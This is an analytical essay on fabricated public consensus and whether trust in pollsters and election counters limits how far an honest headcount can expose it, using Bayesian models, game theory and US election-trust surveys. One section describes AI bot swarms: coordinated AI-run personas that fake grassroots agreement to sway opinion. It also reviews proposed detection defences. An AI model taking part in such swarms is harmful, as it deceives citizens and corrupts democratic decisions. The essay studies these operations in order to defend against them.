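# Trust in the counter: when a verified headcount can expose a fabricated consensus

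## What a headcount is meant to do, and what it would mean for trust to be the limit

A fabricated consensus is a false appearance that many people hold a view or back a side. Governments, parties and companies have long created them with hired crowds, fake accounts and invented figures, and AI systems now make this cheaper. The obvious remedy is a verified headcount, meaning a count of real people or their opinions that follows a stated method, such as a vote tally, a crowd estimate or a probability poll (one that questions a random sample of the population). Most people cannot repeat the count themselves, so they have to trust the counter, which is the pollster, statistical agency, election office or other body that produces or certifies the figure. The remedy may therefore work only where the public trusts the counter, unless some other obstacle stops it first.

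### How a minority comes to look like a majority

Suppose the council of a town of 100 adults plans to sell the waterworks. Thirty adults favour the sale and 70 oppose it. The manipulator is the company that wants to buy the waterworks. It fills the town's online forum with fake residents and publishes an invented poll, until 70 adults appear to favour the sale. Twenty of the opponents will speak up however few people seem to agree with them. The other 50 will speak up only if they believe that at least half the town agrees with them, and they now believe that 30 percent does.

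Suppose 25 of those 50 fall silent and 25 publicly switch to supporting the sale. Their reasons differ. A shopkeeper does not want to offend her customers. A newcomer who knows nothing about waterworks reasons that 70 neighbours are probably right. A contractor expects the sale to go through and wants to be on good terms with the winners. Now 55 real people speak for the sale and 20 speak against it, so 73 percent of those who speak are in favour. Even if the company deletes its fake residents, the sale will still appear to have majority support. This is an allegiance cascade, in which people join a side because others seem to have joined it or seem about to.

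In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) calls what the shopkeeper does preference falsification, which means conveying in public a preference that differs from the one she holds in private. Kuran defines the private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. In his model, each person weighs reputation and integrity. Supporting a side does more for her reputation when more people already support it, and her integrity suffers more the further her public position is from her private one. She ignores her own effect on the outcome because it is so small.

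Everyone's choice then depends on how much support they expect each side to have. If Sᵉ is the share of people whom everyone expects to oppose the government openly, the share who actually do so is

S = g(x(Sᵉ)),

where x(Sᵉ) is the degree of private opposition at which a person is indifferent between the two sides, and g(x) is the share of people whose private opposition exceeds x. The situation is at rest when the expectation confirms itself, that is, when S equals Sᵉ. There can be several such points. In one of Kuran's worked cases nobody opposes the government openly, and this is stable. But if people came to expect open opposition above 20 percent, the most hostile would switch, their switching would bring over the less hostile, and the run would end with everyone in opposition. With other numbers the tipping point is 50 percent and the run stops at 80. With others again there is no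 tipping point, and no change in expectations, however large, starts a run.

Kuran suggests that exposing how widespread preference falsification is could push expectations past the tipping point. A headcount is supposed to provide that exposure. But where his model has no tipping point, even a count that everyone believed would not start a shift in public opinion.

Small differences can decide how far a run goes. Macy and Evtushenko discuss an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which one person in a crowd of 100 will act alone, another will act once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Once the first person acts, all 100 end up acting. But if the person who needs one predecessor is replaced by somebody who needs two, only the first person acts. The two crowds hold almost identical views but behave very differently, which is a good reason to ask people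 privately instead of inferring their opinions from their behaviour.

Kuran's evidence is historical. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah's fall, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Kuran's later *Now out of Never* (1991) gives the same explanation for Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments gave them an "aura of invincibility". These cases illustrate the mechanism more than they test it, because a sudden collapse would also surprise everyone if people had sincerely changed their minds within a few months.

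### Synthetic consensus and its proposed cures

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI can now do the fake residents' job on a national scale. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such agents could plant the same story in many separate communities and like one another's posts, creating what the article calls synthetic consensus. This works on people like the newcomer because agreement among many people is good evidence when they reached their views separately, but a thousand accounts run by one operator express only that operator's view.

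Evidence that this has happened is limited. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which relied on human staff, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, cites an AI-enhanced network of 968 accounts posing as Americans, which the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024. But in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) saw no clear evidence as of October 2026 of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of humans and AI to run such operations first. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI improves the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

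Some laboratory evidence suggests that people drift toward an artificial majority. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds in random pairs, and varied the share of AI agents in the group. When agents made up 75 percent, the humans moved toward the agents' descriptions far more than the agents moved toward theirs. When agents made up a third or a half, groups reached less agreement than all-human groups did. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, but adopted it as it became the norm. The result applies only loosely to politics, because people have little at stake in what to call a shape. But it suggests that suspecting a partner is an AI gives people little protection when there are many AI agents in the group.

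A manipulator can also fake the count itself instead of faking a crowd. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reports on Median Strategies, an unknown polling firm that confessed in August 2026 to inventing two surveys. One gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley then won by half a point. The other put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, nearly 12 points ahead, and Bass cited it as a sign of momentum before deleting the post. The affair shows that a made-up firm can pass for a genuine counter for some weeks.

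The Science article proposes many defences, and nearly all of them need somebody to certify who is real or to vouch for the tool that does.

| Defence | Who has to vouch, and for what |
|---|---|
| Constant detection of improbable coordination | Platforms and public auditors, for which accounts are fake |
| "AI shields" that label or hide suspect posts | Whoever scores the posts |
| Simulated swarms for testing detectors | Researchers, for the detector's power to tell a swarm from a real movement |
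| Labelled AI agents that answer a campaign | An independent overseer, for the finding that the campaign is manipulative |
| Passkeys, cryptographic attestations, proof-of-human checks | The issuer of the credential |
| An "AI Influence Observatory" | A network of universities, civic groups and international bodies, for its incident reports |
| Audited bot-traffic figures, no revenue for swarm content | Auditors, for the split between human and machine traffic |

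Small subscription fees and advance warnings to the public need no certifier, but neither shows how many real people hold a view. Schroeder and colleagues prefer to judge whether accounts are authentic and independent rather than whether posts are true, so that nobody has to be the arbiter of truth. But someone must still decide who counts as a real person, and even personhood credentials, which let people prove they are real without giving their names, need an issuer.

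Certifying is also difficult. Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), an essay by one of the article's co-authors, describes a network of more than a thousand AI-driven accounts that researchers found in 2023 only because its operators had failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals. The researchers' own detector could not tell the accounts from people. More recently, Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, planted AI-written messages in real data and recovered the planted campaigns by grouping suspect messages by time, user and topic. Applied to posts from the 2024 US election, the method found increasing AI content and coordination. Grimme could check the first result against the messages he had planted, but the election posts allowed no such check, so readers have to trust the detector there.

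### What has to go right

A headcount measures real support, which removing fakes cannot do. If a platform removes 40 fake residents from the town forum, the townspeople learn that somebody cheated, but not whether real support stands at 30 or at 60. The counter avoids the fakes by choosing whom to ask, from an electoral roll or a random sample, though online polls lose this advantage if AI systems can pose as respondents. Secrecy lets people who are afraid to speak openly answer truthfully.

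Suppose a pollster questions the whole town in secret and publishes the result: 30 for the sale, 70 against. The shopkeeper learns that most of her customers agree with her. The newcomer loses her evidence, and the contractor now expects the sale to fail. For the false appearance to collapse, though, several things have to hold:

- The count is accurate. If people fear that the pollster will pass on their answers, they will falsify their preferences to the pollster too, and the false majority will come back with an official figure attached.
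- It arrives in time. It has to precede the council's vote, and it also has to precede real conversion. If ten people have by then sincerely talked themselves into the sale, an honest poll will find 40 in favour.
- People see it. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, Schroeder and colleagues note, 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025. They fear that journalists and officials may take a fabricated consensus among the connected for national opinion and that it will travel on by radio and word of mouth, while corrections stay online. This is a reasoned risk; they did not measure it.
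- People believe it, and believe that others do. The shopkeeper may accept the figure and still keep quiet if she thinks her customers dismissed it. Ideally the result becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
- People are willing to act on it. A tenant whose landlord wants the sale may stay silent in full knowledge that 70 of 100 agree with her.

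### Trust as a binding constraint

Trust is thus one requirement among several, and to call it the limit is to make a claim about the others as well. Economists have a term for this. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, asked which reforms a poor country should attempt first, given that no government can carry out the whole list. They advise going for the binding constraint, the one whose relaxation would bring the largest direct gain. In their notation, a small increase in distortion τⱼ changes welfare u by

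du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ.

Here λⱼ is the direct gain from easing distortion j a little. The sum adds up the indirect effects on other distorted activities, which arise through the gap between each activity's value to society (μᵢˢ) and its value to private agents (μᵢᵖ). Reformers should rank constraints by λ, not by the size of τ. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from ending the tax if it lacks projects worth investing in. By the same logic, deep public distrust of pollsters does not prove that distrust is what stops a poll from working.

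Trust is the limit on a headcount, then, if raising trust alone would change the outcome more than raising any one of accuracy, speed, reach or willingness to act. In the earlier example of 50 opponents who hid their views, suppose an accurate count comes out in time. In a distrustful town, 80 percent of the opponents see it, 40 percent of those believe it, and half of the believers act, so eight people speak up. In a poorly connected town, only 20 percent see it, 80 percent of those believe it, and half of the believers act, so four people speak up.

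| People who speak up, out of 50 | Distrustful town | Poorly connected town |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 8 | 4 |
| If everyone who sees the count believes it | 20 | 5 |
| If everyone sees the count | 10 | 20 |
| If everyone who believes the count acts | 16 | 8 |

Trust is the limit in the distrustful town and hardly matters in the other. The multiplication is crude because it treats people as acting independently, whereas in a cascade a few extra believers may lead everyone to act, or no one.

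More trust helps only if the count is accurate. If more voters had trusted Median Strategies, more of them would have been wrong.

Hausmann and colleagues also explain how to recognise a binding constraint. If a shortage of savings limits growth, borrowers should be paying high interest rates, as they were in Brazil, where the real overnight rate exceeded 30 percent. In El Salvador, loans were cheap and a surge of money from emigrants did not raise investment, so savings were not the limit. The equivalent test for trust is to compare people who saw the same figure from counters they trusted to different degrees. If they responded alike, trust was not what limited the count's effect.

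The limiting constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions, harmless at first, led to a banking crisis. In the distrustful town, once everyone who sees the count believes it, willingness to act becomes the limit.

A blog post from the Inter-American Development Bank criticizes the method for seldom yielding priorities, because almost any problem is a major constraint in some context. A study of trust could just as easily find a setting in which trust matters and stop there. A fair test compares trust with other possible constraints in the same setting and specifies beforehand which outcome to measure, since trust might determine what people believe about the majority without determining what they do.

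Three claims need to be kept separate. The strong claim is that a count from a distrusted counter has no effect at all. Good evidence of people moving toward a figure whose source they distrusted would refute it. The weak claim is that less trust means less effect. Few would dispute this, and the arithmetic of belief mostly supports it, but it could be true even if trust mattered little. The rival claim is that something else limits the effect first, such as the count being wrong or late, few people seeing it, or those who believe it not daring to act. The weak and rival claims can both be true, as in the poorly connected town, where perfect trust would bring out one more person.

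A manipulator who fears an honest count can discredit the counter or capture it. Discrediting means making people disbelieve an honest counter without changing its figures. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms could do this by slowly spreading coordinated doubt about electoral commissions and statistics bureaus. Capture means gaining control of a counter, or setting up a compliant one, so that it reports what the manipulator wants. Public trust then helps the manipulator, because people who trust the counter will believe the false figure.

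## How much a distrusted count should change anyone's mind

In the earlier example of a town deciding whether to sell its waterworks, a newcomer who knows nothing about the subject sees a large majority for the sale on the online forum. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this crowd is fake. The town's pollster investigates and announces that it is, but she isn't sure the pollster is honest. How much should the announcement change her mind?

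### The ceiling that trust puts on evidence

Let t be the probability she assigns to the pollster being honest. An honest pollster investigates and gets the answer wrong with probability e. A dishonest one does not investigate and says "the crowd is fake" with probability b, whatever the truth.

If the crowd is fake, the announcement can come from an honest pollster who got it right, with probability t(1 − e), or from a dishonest one, with probability (1 − t)b. If the crowd is real, it can come from an honest pollster who made a mistake, with probability te, or again from a dishonest one, with probability (1 − t)b. Dividing the total for a fake crowd by the total for a real one gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the announcement is if the crowd is fake than if it is real:

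LR = [t(1 − e) + (1 − t)b] / [te + (1 − t)b].

She updates by multiplying her odds by this ratio. If she starts at 30 percent, her odds are 3 to 7, and a ratio of 7 would raise them to 21 to 7, or 75 percent.

Suppose honest pollsters err 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that she feels certain this pollster, if dishonest, would call the crowd fake (b = 1), because the pollster's friends all oppose the sale.

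| Her trust in the pollster (t) | Likelihood ratio | Her belief that the crowd is fake | Ratio if honest pollsters never erred | Belief in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 | 89% | no limit | 100% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 74% | 10 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 44% | 2 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 34% | 1.25 | 35% |

The term (1 − t)b appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it pulls the ratio toward 1 even when e is zero. With perfect accuracy the ratio is 1 + t/[(1 − t)b], or 1/(1 − t) when b = 1, and no improvement in the pollster's methods can raise it further. For the newcomer, trust is the binding constraint. At t = 0.5, eliminating every error would move her from 44 percent to 46, while raising her trust to 0.9 with the errors unchanged would move her to 74.

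Other numbers reverse the result. Suppose the pollster uses a crude fake-account detector that errs 40 percent of the time. At t = 0.5, the announcement brings the newcomer only to 33 percent. Complete trust would bring her to 39 percent and perfect accuracy to 46, so improving the detector could help more than building trust. When b = 1, complete trust helps more than perfect accuracy whenever 1 − t is larger than e/(1 − e). For small error rates, this roughly means that she thinks a lie is more likely than an honest mistake. A good probability poll has a small enough error rate that even mild suspicion reduces its influence more than error does. This is much less clear for software that detects AI-run accounts, since its error rate in real use may be high or unknown.

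Under the formula, the strong claim that a count from a distrusted counter has no effect at all is true only at t = 0. As long as she thinks the pollster might be honest, and an honest pollster does better than a coin toss, the ratio is above 1 and her belief should shift a little. At t = 0.2 it should shift by four points, which a survey of ordinary size could easily miss.

### When a doubtful counter can still persuade

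So far the newcomer has assumed that a dishonest pollster would call the crowd fake. Suppose she suspects instead that the pollster is paid by the company that wants to buy the waterworks. Such a pollster would nearly always vouch for the crowd, so b might be 0.1. With her trust still at 0.5, the ratio is now 7 and her belief rises to 75 percent, slightly higher than when her trust was 0.9 and she expected a dishonest pollster to call the crowd fake. If b were zero, the ratio would be 19 at any level of trust above zero, because only an honest pollster could have called the crowd fake.

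The same logic makes a distrusted counter believable when the result goes against the counter's own side. A dishonest pollster whose friends oppose the sale would never announce that the crowd is real. If the pollster does announce it, the newcomer's belief that the crowd is fake should fall from 30 percent to about 2 percent, however little she trusts the pollster in general. A town worried about distrust could therefore ask a supporter of the sale to check the supporters' crowd. But this depends on what people believe about the counter's leanings, and a manipulator can try to change those beliefs, for instance by spreading the story that the supporter has changed sides.

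A second counter can also help, if people do not think the two would be corrupt together. Let another pollster, whom the newcomer also trusts at 0.5 and whom she also expects to call the crowd fake if dishonest, reach the same conclusion. If the honesty of one tells her nothing about the honesty of the other, the two ratios multiply to about 3.4 and her belief reaches 60 percent. But if she thinks that both are honest or both are captured, the chance of hearing two such announcements is

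- t(1 − e)² + (1 − t) = 0.951 if the crowd is fake, and
- te² + (1 − t) = 0.501 if the crowd is real.

The ratio is 1.9, and she ends at 45 percent, one point higher than with a single pollster. More pollsters of this kind would never raise the ratio to 2. Five pollsters with separate reasons to be honest would give a ratio of 22, higher than a single pollster she trusts completely would give. So who pays and appoints the counters matters more than whether they draw different samples, and two polling firms with one owner count for little more than one.

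### Believing the count and daring to act on it

Even a fully persuaded newcomer may follow the crowd if she thinks her neighbours dismissed the count. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Chwe (2001) treats this as a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if others do, as in an antigovernment protest. Chwe points out that sending everyone the message "let's all participate" is not enough, because each person must also know that the others know about it.

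The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a more everyday example. Every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

Some field evidence suggests that this matters. In an account for CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, Chwe describes an experiment by Arias with a radio soap opera about violence against women. Villagers who listened at home on a CD player did not change their attitudes significantly. The programme did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The chance to talk at meetings could explain part of the difference there, but it is a weaker explanation for the loudspeaker's effect.

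Economists have put numbers on the pull of public information. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, imagine people who each choose an action and want it to be close both to the true state of the world and to what everyone else chooses. Each person sees a public signal y, which everyone knows that everyone sees, and a private signal xᵢ of her own. If α is the precision of the public signal, β the precision of the private one, and r the weight that people put on matching one another, the only equilibrium is

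aᵢ = [αy + β(1 − r)xᵢ] / [α + β(1 − r)].

Suppose the public and private signals are equally precise. Somebody who cares only about the truth (r = 0) gives them equal weight. The public signal gets two-thirds of the weight at r = 0.5 and five-sixths at r = 0.8. The extra weight comes from reasoning about what others think, not from gullibility, and each further step of that reasoning relies more on the signal everybody saw. A person's private signal makes up half of her own estimate, a quarter of her estimate of what others think on average, and an eighth of her estimate of what they think others think.

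In the town, the crowd on the forum is a public signal. The newcomer sees it and knows that her neighbours see it, so it can guide her behaviour even after she has privately come to doubt it. An honest count can displace it only if the count is about as public. This does carry a risk, because people will overreact to the count's errors as well. Morris and Shin show that a more precise public signal can leave everyone worse off if r is above 0.5 and

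β/α > 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)].

But the right-hand side is never less than 8, so people would need private information at least eight times as precise as the public signal. Few townspeople know that much about what their neighbours think. The result is therefore a poor argument for withholding an honest count.

The model assumes that everyone agrees on how precise the public signal is, but distrust breaks that assumption. Take the 50 opponents of the sale who keep quiet unless they expect enough company. Suppose each will now speak up only if she thinks the crowd is probably fake and expects at least 30 of the 50 to speak. Half of them trust the university's pollster at 0.9 and the trade union's pollster at 0.2, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone knows this split.

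The university's pollster announces to the whole town that the crowd is fake. The university's 25 followers move to 74 percent and the union's followers to 34 percent. The university's followers can therefore expect at most 25 people to speak, so they stay silent.

Next, the union's pollster reaches the same conclusion but tells only the union's members. All 50 now think that the crowd is probably fake, but nobody speaks. The university's followers have not heard about the second report. The union's followers know that all 50 are convinced, but they also know that the university's followers do not know this and will keep quiet. Everyone can expect everyone else to speak only once the two pollsters present their conclusion together at a town meeting. No one's trust in either pollster has changed since the second report. After that report, people kept quiet because of what they expected of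 others, and a survey that asked each of them "do you trust the count?" would not have revealed this.

### Three routes for the manipulator

A manipulator who wants the sale to look popular can fake the crowd, discredit the counter or take control of the counter. These methods differ in how much they cost, how much secrecy they need and what happens when somebody exposes them.

| Route | Cost | Need for secrecy | After exposure |
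|---|---|---|---|
| Fake the crowd | Accounts or hired people for every new cause; AI lowers the price | High, since a crowd that people know to be fake persuades nobody | The false evidence disappears, but real people who joined because of it may stay |
| Discredit the counter | One campaign can weaken many later counts | Low, since a politician can denounce pollsters on television | Doubts can outlast the campaign, especially if people distrust whoever exposed it |
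| Capture the counter | High for a national institution, low for an invented polling firm | High, since the figures are worth only as much as people trust them | People stop believing the captured counter and perhaps honest ones too |

Moderate distrust of the pollster is enough to keep the newcomer's belief that the crowd is fake under 50 percent. With e = 0.05 and b = 1, this happens when t falls below about 0.62, so a 40 percent suspicion that the pollster is lying is enough. Less distrust is needed if the crowd is more convincing. If she had thought before the count that there was only a 10 percent chance the crowd was fake, a pollster she trusted at 0.9 would raise that to just 42 percent, and she would need to trust the pollster at about 0.94 to reach 50. Better fake crowds and attacks on counters therefore reinforce each other.

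A manipulator gains most from secretly taking over a pollster when people trust the pollster most, which is also when the pollster is hardest to discredit. Suppose a newcomer believes there is a 30 percent chance that the crowd is fake, and expects a dishonest pollster to vouch for it. If her trust in the pollster is 0.9, the captured pollster's announcement that the crowd is real lowers her estimate to 6 percent. If her trust is 0.5, the announcement lowers it only to 19 percent. People who have grown suspicious of official figures should discount them, and economists have used Argentina's falsified inflation statistics to test whether they do.

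The manipulator can also leave the honest pollster alone and set up a second one. Suppose the honest pollster reports that the crowd is fake, the manipulator's pollster reports that it is real, and townspeople expect that each, if dishonest, would give the report it gave. A person who trusts the honest pollster at 0.9 and the manipulator's at 0.2 ends up 70 percent confident that the crowd is fake. Her neighbour, who has the same starting belief but the opposite trust, ends up 7 percent confident. Both have reasoned correctly from the same two reports. If the manipulator only needs to prevent joint action, splitting the town may be enough.

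Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, studies a government that controls information to prevent an uprising, which succeeds only if enough citizens join. Citizens know only imperfectly how much resistance the regime can put up, and the regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is to anyone who takes the information at face value. The game has a single equilibrium, so Edmond can trace how it shifts as the information changes.

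A regime becomes harder to overthrow when the number of signals stays fixed and each becomes precise enough. Adding more signals has the opposite effect if the cost of manipulating them rises with their number, unless the regime has strong economies of scale in controlling information.

For headcounts, this suggests that one very precise national poll may help a government that can manipulate it, whereas having many counters hurts a government that must manipulate each one separately. The exception about economies of scale repeats the earlier point about counters who are honest or captured together. If a single order or owner can manipulate ten pollsters, the ten offer little more protection than one.

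### Discrediting by conspiracy theory

In the formula at the start of this section, a report can lose its force but never backfire. Some critics of populist leaders have the impression that their criticism does backfire. *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2024), revised as *A Model of Populism as a Conspiracy Theory* (2025), presents a model in which it can. The model is about the news media and a politician's competence, but the media's role is close to that of a counter.

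In Szeidl and Szucs's model, a politician is competent with probability q. The media receive a fairly accurate signal of her competence and report it. Before they do, she can pay to spread a story that the media conspire to call her incompetent because they dislike her ideology. The story is false, because each real outlet is too small to sway an election and so gains nothing by lying. But some voters are receptive, and hearing the story raises their belief in the conspiracy from zero to some probability c. Szeidl and Szucs assume this jump in the main model rather than deriving it. After the jump, the voters reason carefully, even about how the conspirators would behave if they existed.

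In the basic case receptive voters are a minority, the story is cheap to spread, and the media's dislike of the politician's ideology is so strong that, if they could conspire, they would want her out even if she were competent. Then the only politicians who really spread the story are incompetent ones, because a competent politician expects praise. In the imagined world, though, every politician in her position spreads it, since the conspirators attack her regardless. When the media are very accurate, a receptive voter who has heard both the story and the criticism thinks her competent with probability

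cq / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)].

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the voter still gives the politician a one in six chance after very accurate media criticize her, whereas without the story he would give her almost none. His belief in the conspiracy also rises from 20 percent to 33, because a complaining politician and a press that attacks her are exactly what he would expect to see if there were a conspiracy. He overlooks that he hears the story mainly when a politician has something to fear from honest criticism.

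Suppose that the media are right 90 percent of the time. After hearing the story alone, the voter puts the chance that the politician is competent at 16.7 percent. Criticism raises this to 17.9 percent, and praise would lower it to zero. Szeidl and Szucs call this inversion. Among politicians who spread the story, competent ones exist only in the imagined world, so whatever makes that world more credible makes her look more competent. The rise is only about one point, though, and the voter had put the chance at 50 percent before hearing the story. The story protects her from most of the damage an honest report would do, but it does not by itself make her popular.

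The evidence for inversion is suggestive. In a 2023 poll of 488 Republicans who intended to vote in the presidential primaries, 41 percent said that an indictment of Donald Trump over classified documents would make them more likely to vote for him, and 4 percent said less likely. But people are poor judges of what influences them, and some may have answered to show support for their side rather than to report a real belief, which is called expressive responding. Donations are harder to dismiss. In Szeidl and Szucs's 2025 slides for *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities*, scandals involving Republican members of Congress raised donations from Trump's donors by about $20,000, from a usual level of about $16,000, while donations from other Republican donors did not change detectably. Trump's donors may simply have rallied to a member in trouble, or taken the attack as proof that the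 member was a real opponent of the elite. Szeidl and Szucs consider the second explanation plausible and leave it out of their model only for simplicity.

Several of the model's other results carry over to counters:

- The story works only if the accused have a motive. If the media would rather keep a competent politician despite disagreeing with her, voters do not believe in the conspiracy and nobody spreads it. A pollster with no visible quarrel with the manipulator should be similarly hard to discredit.
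- Popular politicians gain most from it. With c = 0.2, a politician whom voters thought 80 percent likely to be competent keeps 44 percent after story and criticism. One who started at 20 percent keeps 5.
- Better evidence invites bigger conspiracies. An outlet that lies alone bears the cost of lying and shares the benefit with all the others, so voters will not believe that it would go to great lengths. Conspirators who pool their interests have a stronger motive, and the politician can blame them even for evidence that would be costly to fabricate.

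The last result is consistent with the two-pollster calculation. The manipulator can bring the newcomer from 60 percent back to 45 just by persuading her that the two pollsters take orders from the same people, without lowering her trust in either one.

Discrediting a source can also leave its audience open to capture by another. In an earlier draft of *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2022), voters who distrust the established media look for other sources, and a new outlet attracts them by strengthening the belief that made them look. Their distrust also spreads to subjects unrelated to the politician, such as climate and vaccines. A campaign against election pollsters might therefore reduce trust in a statistical agency that nobody attacked.

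*The Populist Paradox* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2026) recommends economic help for disadvantaged people, including those who have lost jobs to deindustrialization, as a remedy, on the grounds that inequality makes it easier to believe that elites work against everyone else. In the formula, this would raise t by removing the supposed motive for lying. It would work too slowly to help a pollster a week before a vote.

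### How reasonable people stay divided over whom to trust

Under the formula, a report changes the listener's opinion of the counter as well as of the crowd, so distrust of an honest counter may not wear off as good reports accumulate. The newcomer began with a 30 percent chance that the crowd was fake and a 50 percent chance that the pollster was honest. After the announcement, she puts the chance of a fake crowd at 44 percent, but her trust in the pollster has dropped to 24 percent. Her trust fell because she had thought the crowd was probably real, and a dishonest pollster was more likely than an honest one to deny that.

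Her neighbour trusted the pollster just as much but already thought it 70 percent likely that the crowd was fake, so his trust drops only to 40 percent. If the pollster then calls another crowd fake, and each starts with the same suspicion as before, her belief that it is fake rises from 30 percent to 35 and his from 70 to 79. An honest counter who keeps finding fake crowds may therefore lose trust fastest among the people who most need to hear about them.

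Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, develop the long-run version of this problem. In their model, people face a new question in every period, such as how effective masks are or how much fraud there was in an election, and never learn the right answer. Each person also has her own reasoning to go on. For an election, she might consider what she saw at her polling place and how hard she thinks it would be to cheat. She knows that her reasoning is unreliable but is certain that it has no political slant, so she trusts a source more the more often its reports agree with what she would have concluded on her own.

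Her reasoning may have a slight slant all the same. In the simplest version of the model, after very many periods, her trust in a source settles at

trust = source's accuracy + (her slant × source's slant) / accuracy of her own reasoning.

Accuracy is the correlation with the truth, and slant is the correlation with one side's position after allowing for the truth. Suppose a person's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.1 and a slant of 0.05 to the right. She gives a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 a trust of 0.6, which matches its accuracy. She gives a source with an accuracy of only 0.3 and a rightward slant of 0.7 a trust of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so she trusts it more than the more accurate neutral source. Someone with the same accuracy but an equal slant to the left would give the slanted source a trust of −0.05.

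The error comes from dividing by a small number. Her own reasoning is so noisy that even a perfect source would agree with it only slightly more often than chance, so she has to infer a lot from small differences in agreement. If her reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5, she would give the slanted source 0.37 and choose the neutral one. This suggests that giving people a better way to check a count for themselves could improve trust more than giving them more counts. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing a diverse range of sources can reduce disagreement, but can also leave it unchanged or make it worse. People who are unsure how good their own reasoning is may also become overconfident in it, because that is the only way to reconcile what they observe with their certainty that they have no slant.

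The assumption that people are certain of their own neutrality sounds extreme as a description of real people, but a good deal of psychological research finds that people underestimate their biases, and the main results hold if people admit to a small one. The assumption also gives people a standard for judging sources. Without one, they could never learn whether a source was accurate, useless or reporting the opposite of the truth.

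Other features fit less well. The formula describes where trust ends up after endless comparisons, but a voter sees a national election only every few years and may remember little about the last one. She may instead take her opinion of election officials from a party leader, with no comparison, which is closer to Szeidl and Szucs's account. People in the model also choose sources only for accuracy, while real people may follow a pollster or a news channel because it is entertaining or because their friends do.

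The truth also comes out more often than it does in the model. An official election result eventually shows how accurate the earlier polls were, at least to people who accept it. On election night, anyone could see that Median Strategies, the polling firm that invented a 23-point lead in Wisconsin, was badly wrong. Learned trust should work better for pollsters in election years than for people who estimate crowd sizes or the share of fake accounts, because those estimates are never checked against an official answer.

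A more basic problem with all of these models, including the simple formula, is that they assume each person has some level of trust before a report arrives and reasons from it. Experiments on motivated reasoning about polls suggest that many people instead decide how far to trust a pollster after seeing whether they like the result. Anyone who does this has one value of t for welcome figures and another for unwelcome ones, and a campaign to raise trust in the pollster might raise only the value that was already high.

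## Surveys of who trusts pollsters, fact-checkers and election officials

Surveys in the United States show trust in the vote count moving toward the winning side after an election, as it should if people decide how far to trust a counter after seeing its result. After Donald Trump lost in 2020, 22 percent of Republicans had confidence in the national vote count, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After he won in 2024, more than 80 percent did, according to the University of California San Diego. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the San Diego figure fell to 52 percent. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026), which compares these polls, describes the MIT question only as similar to San Diego's, but a difference in wording could hardly explain a rise of about 60 points.

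### Before and after the same election

The 2024 election allows a closer comparison because several pollsters asked the same question within weeks before and after it. *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024* (Kousser, Prather and colleagues, 2026) reports the San Diego series, which uses online samples matched to the voting-age population. ABC News' *Republicans' trust in accuracy of US elections jumps after Trump's win* (2025) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll of 1,251 adults from a random-sample panel. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) uses a panel of the same 6,175 adults surveyed in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so changes in its results cannot come from different people answering. Pew Research Center's *Voters Broadly Positive About How Elections Were Conducted* (2024) covers the running of the election and the counting of ballots.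 Some of the October figures for ballots come from Pew Research Center's *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S* (2026).

| What people had confidence in, and which answers count | Republicans or Trump supporters, before → after | Democrats or Harris supporters, before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National count: "a great deal" or "quite a bit" | about 20% → 60% | about 70% → 60% | ABC News |
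| Fairness of US elections: agree | 28% → 55% | 82% → 74% | Good Authority |
| National count: "very" or "somewhat" confident | 54% → 82% | 89% → 77% | Kousser and colleagues |
| Running of elections across the country: "very" or "somewhat" well | 57% → 93% | 90% → 84% | Pew Research Center |
| Count of in-person votes: "very" or "somewhat" confident | 77% → 94% | 93% → 86% | Pew Research Center |
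| Count of mail votes: "very" or "somewhat" confident | 38% → 72% | 85% → 78% | Pew Research Center |

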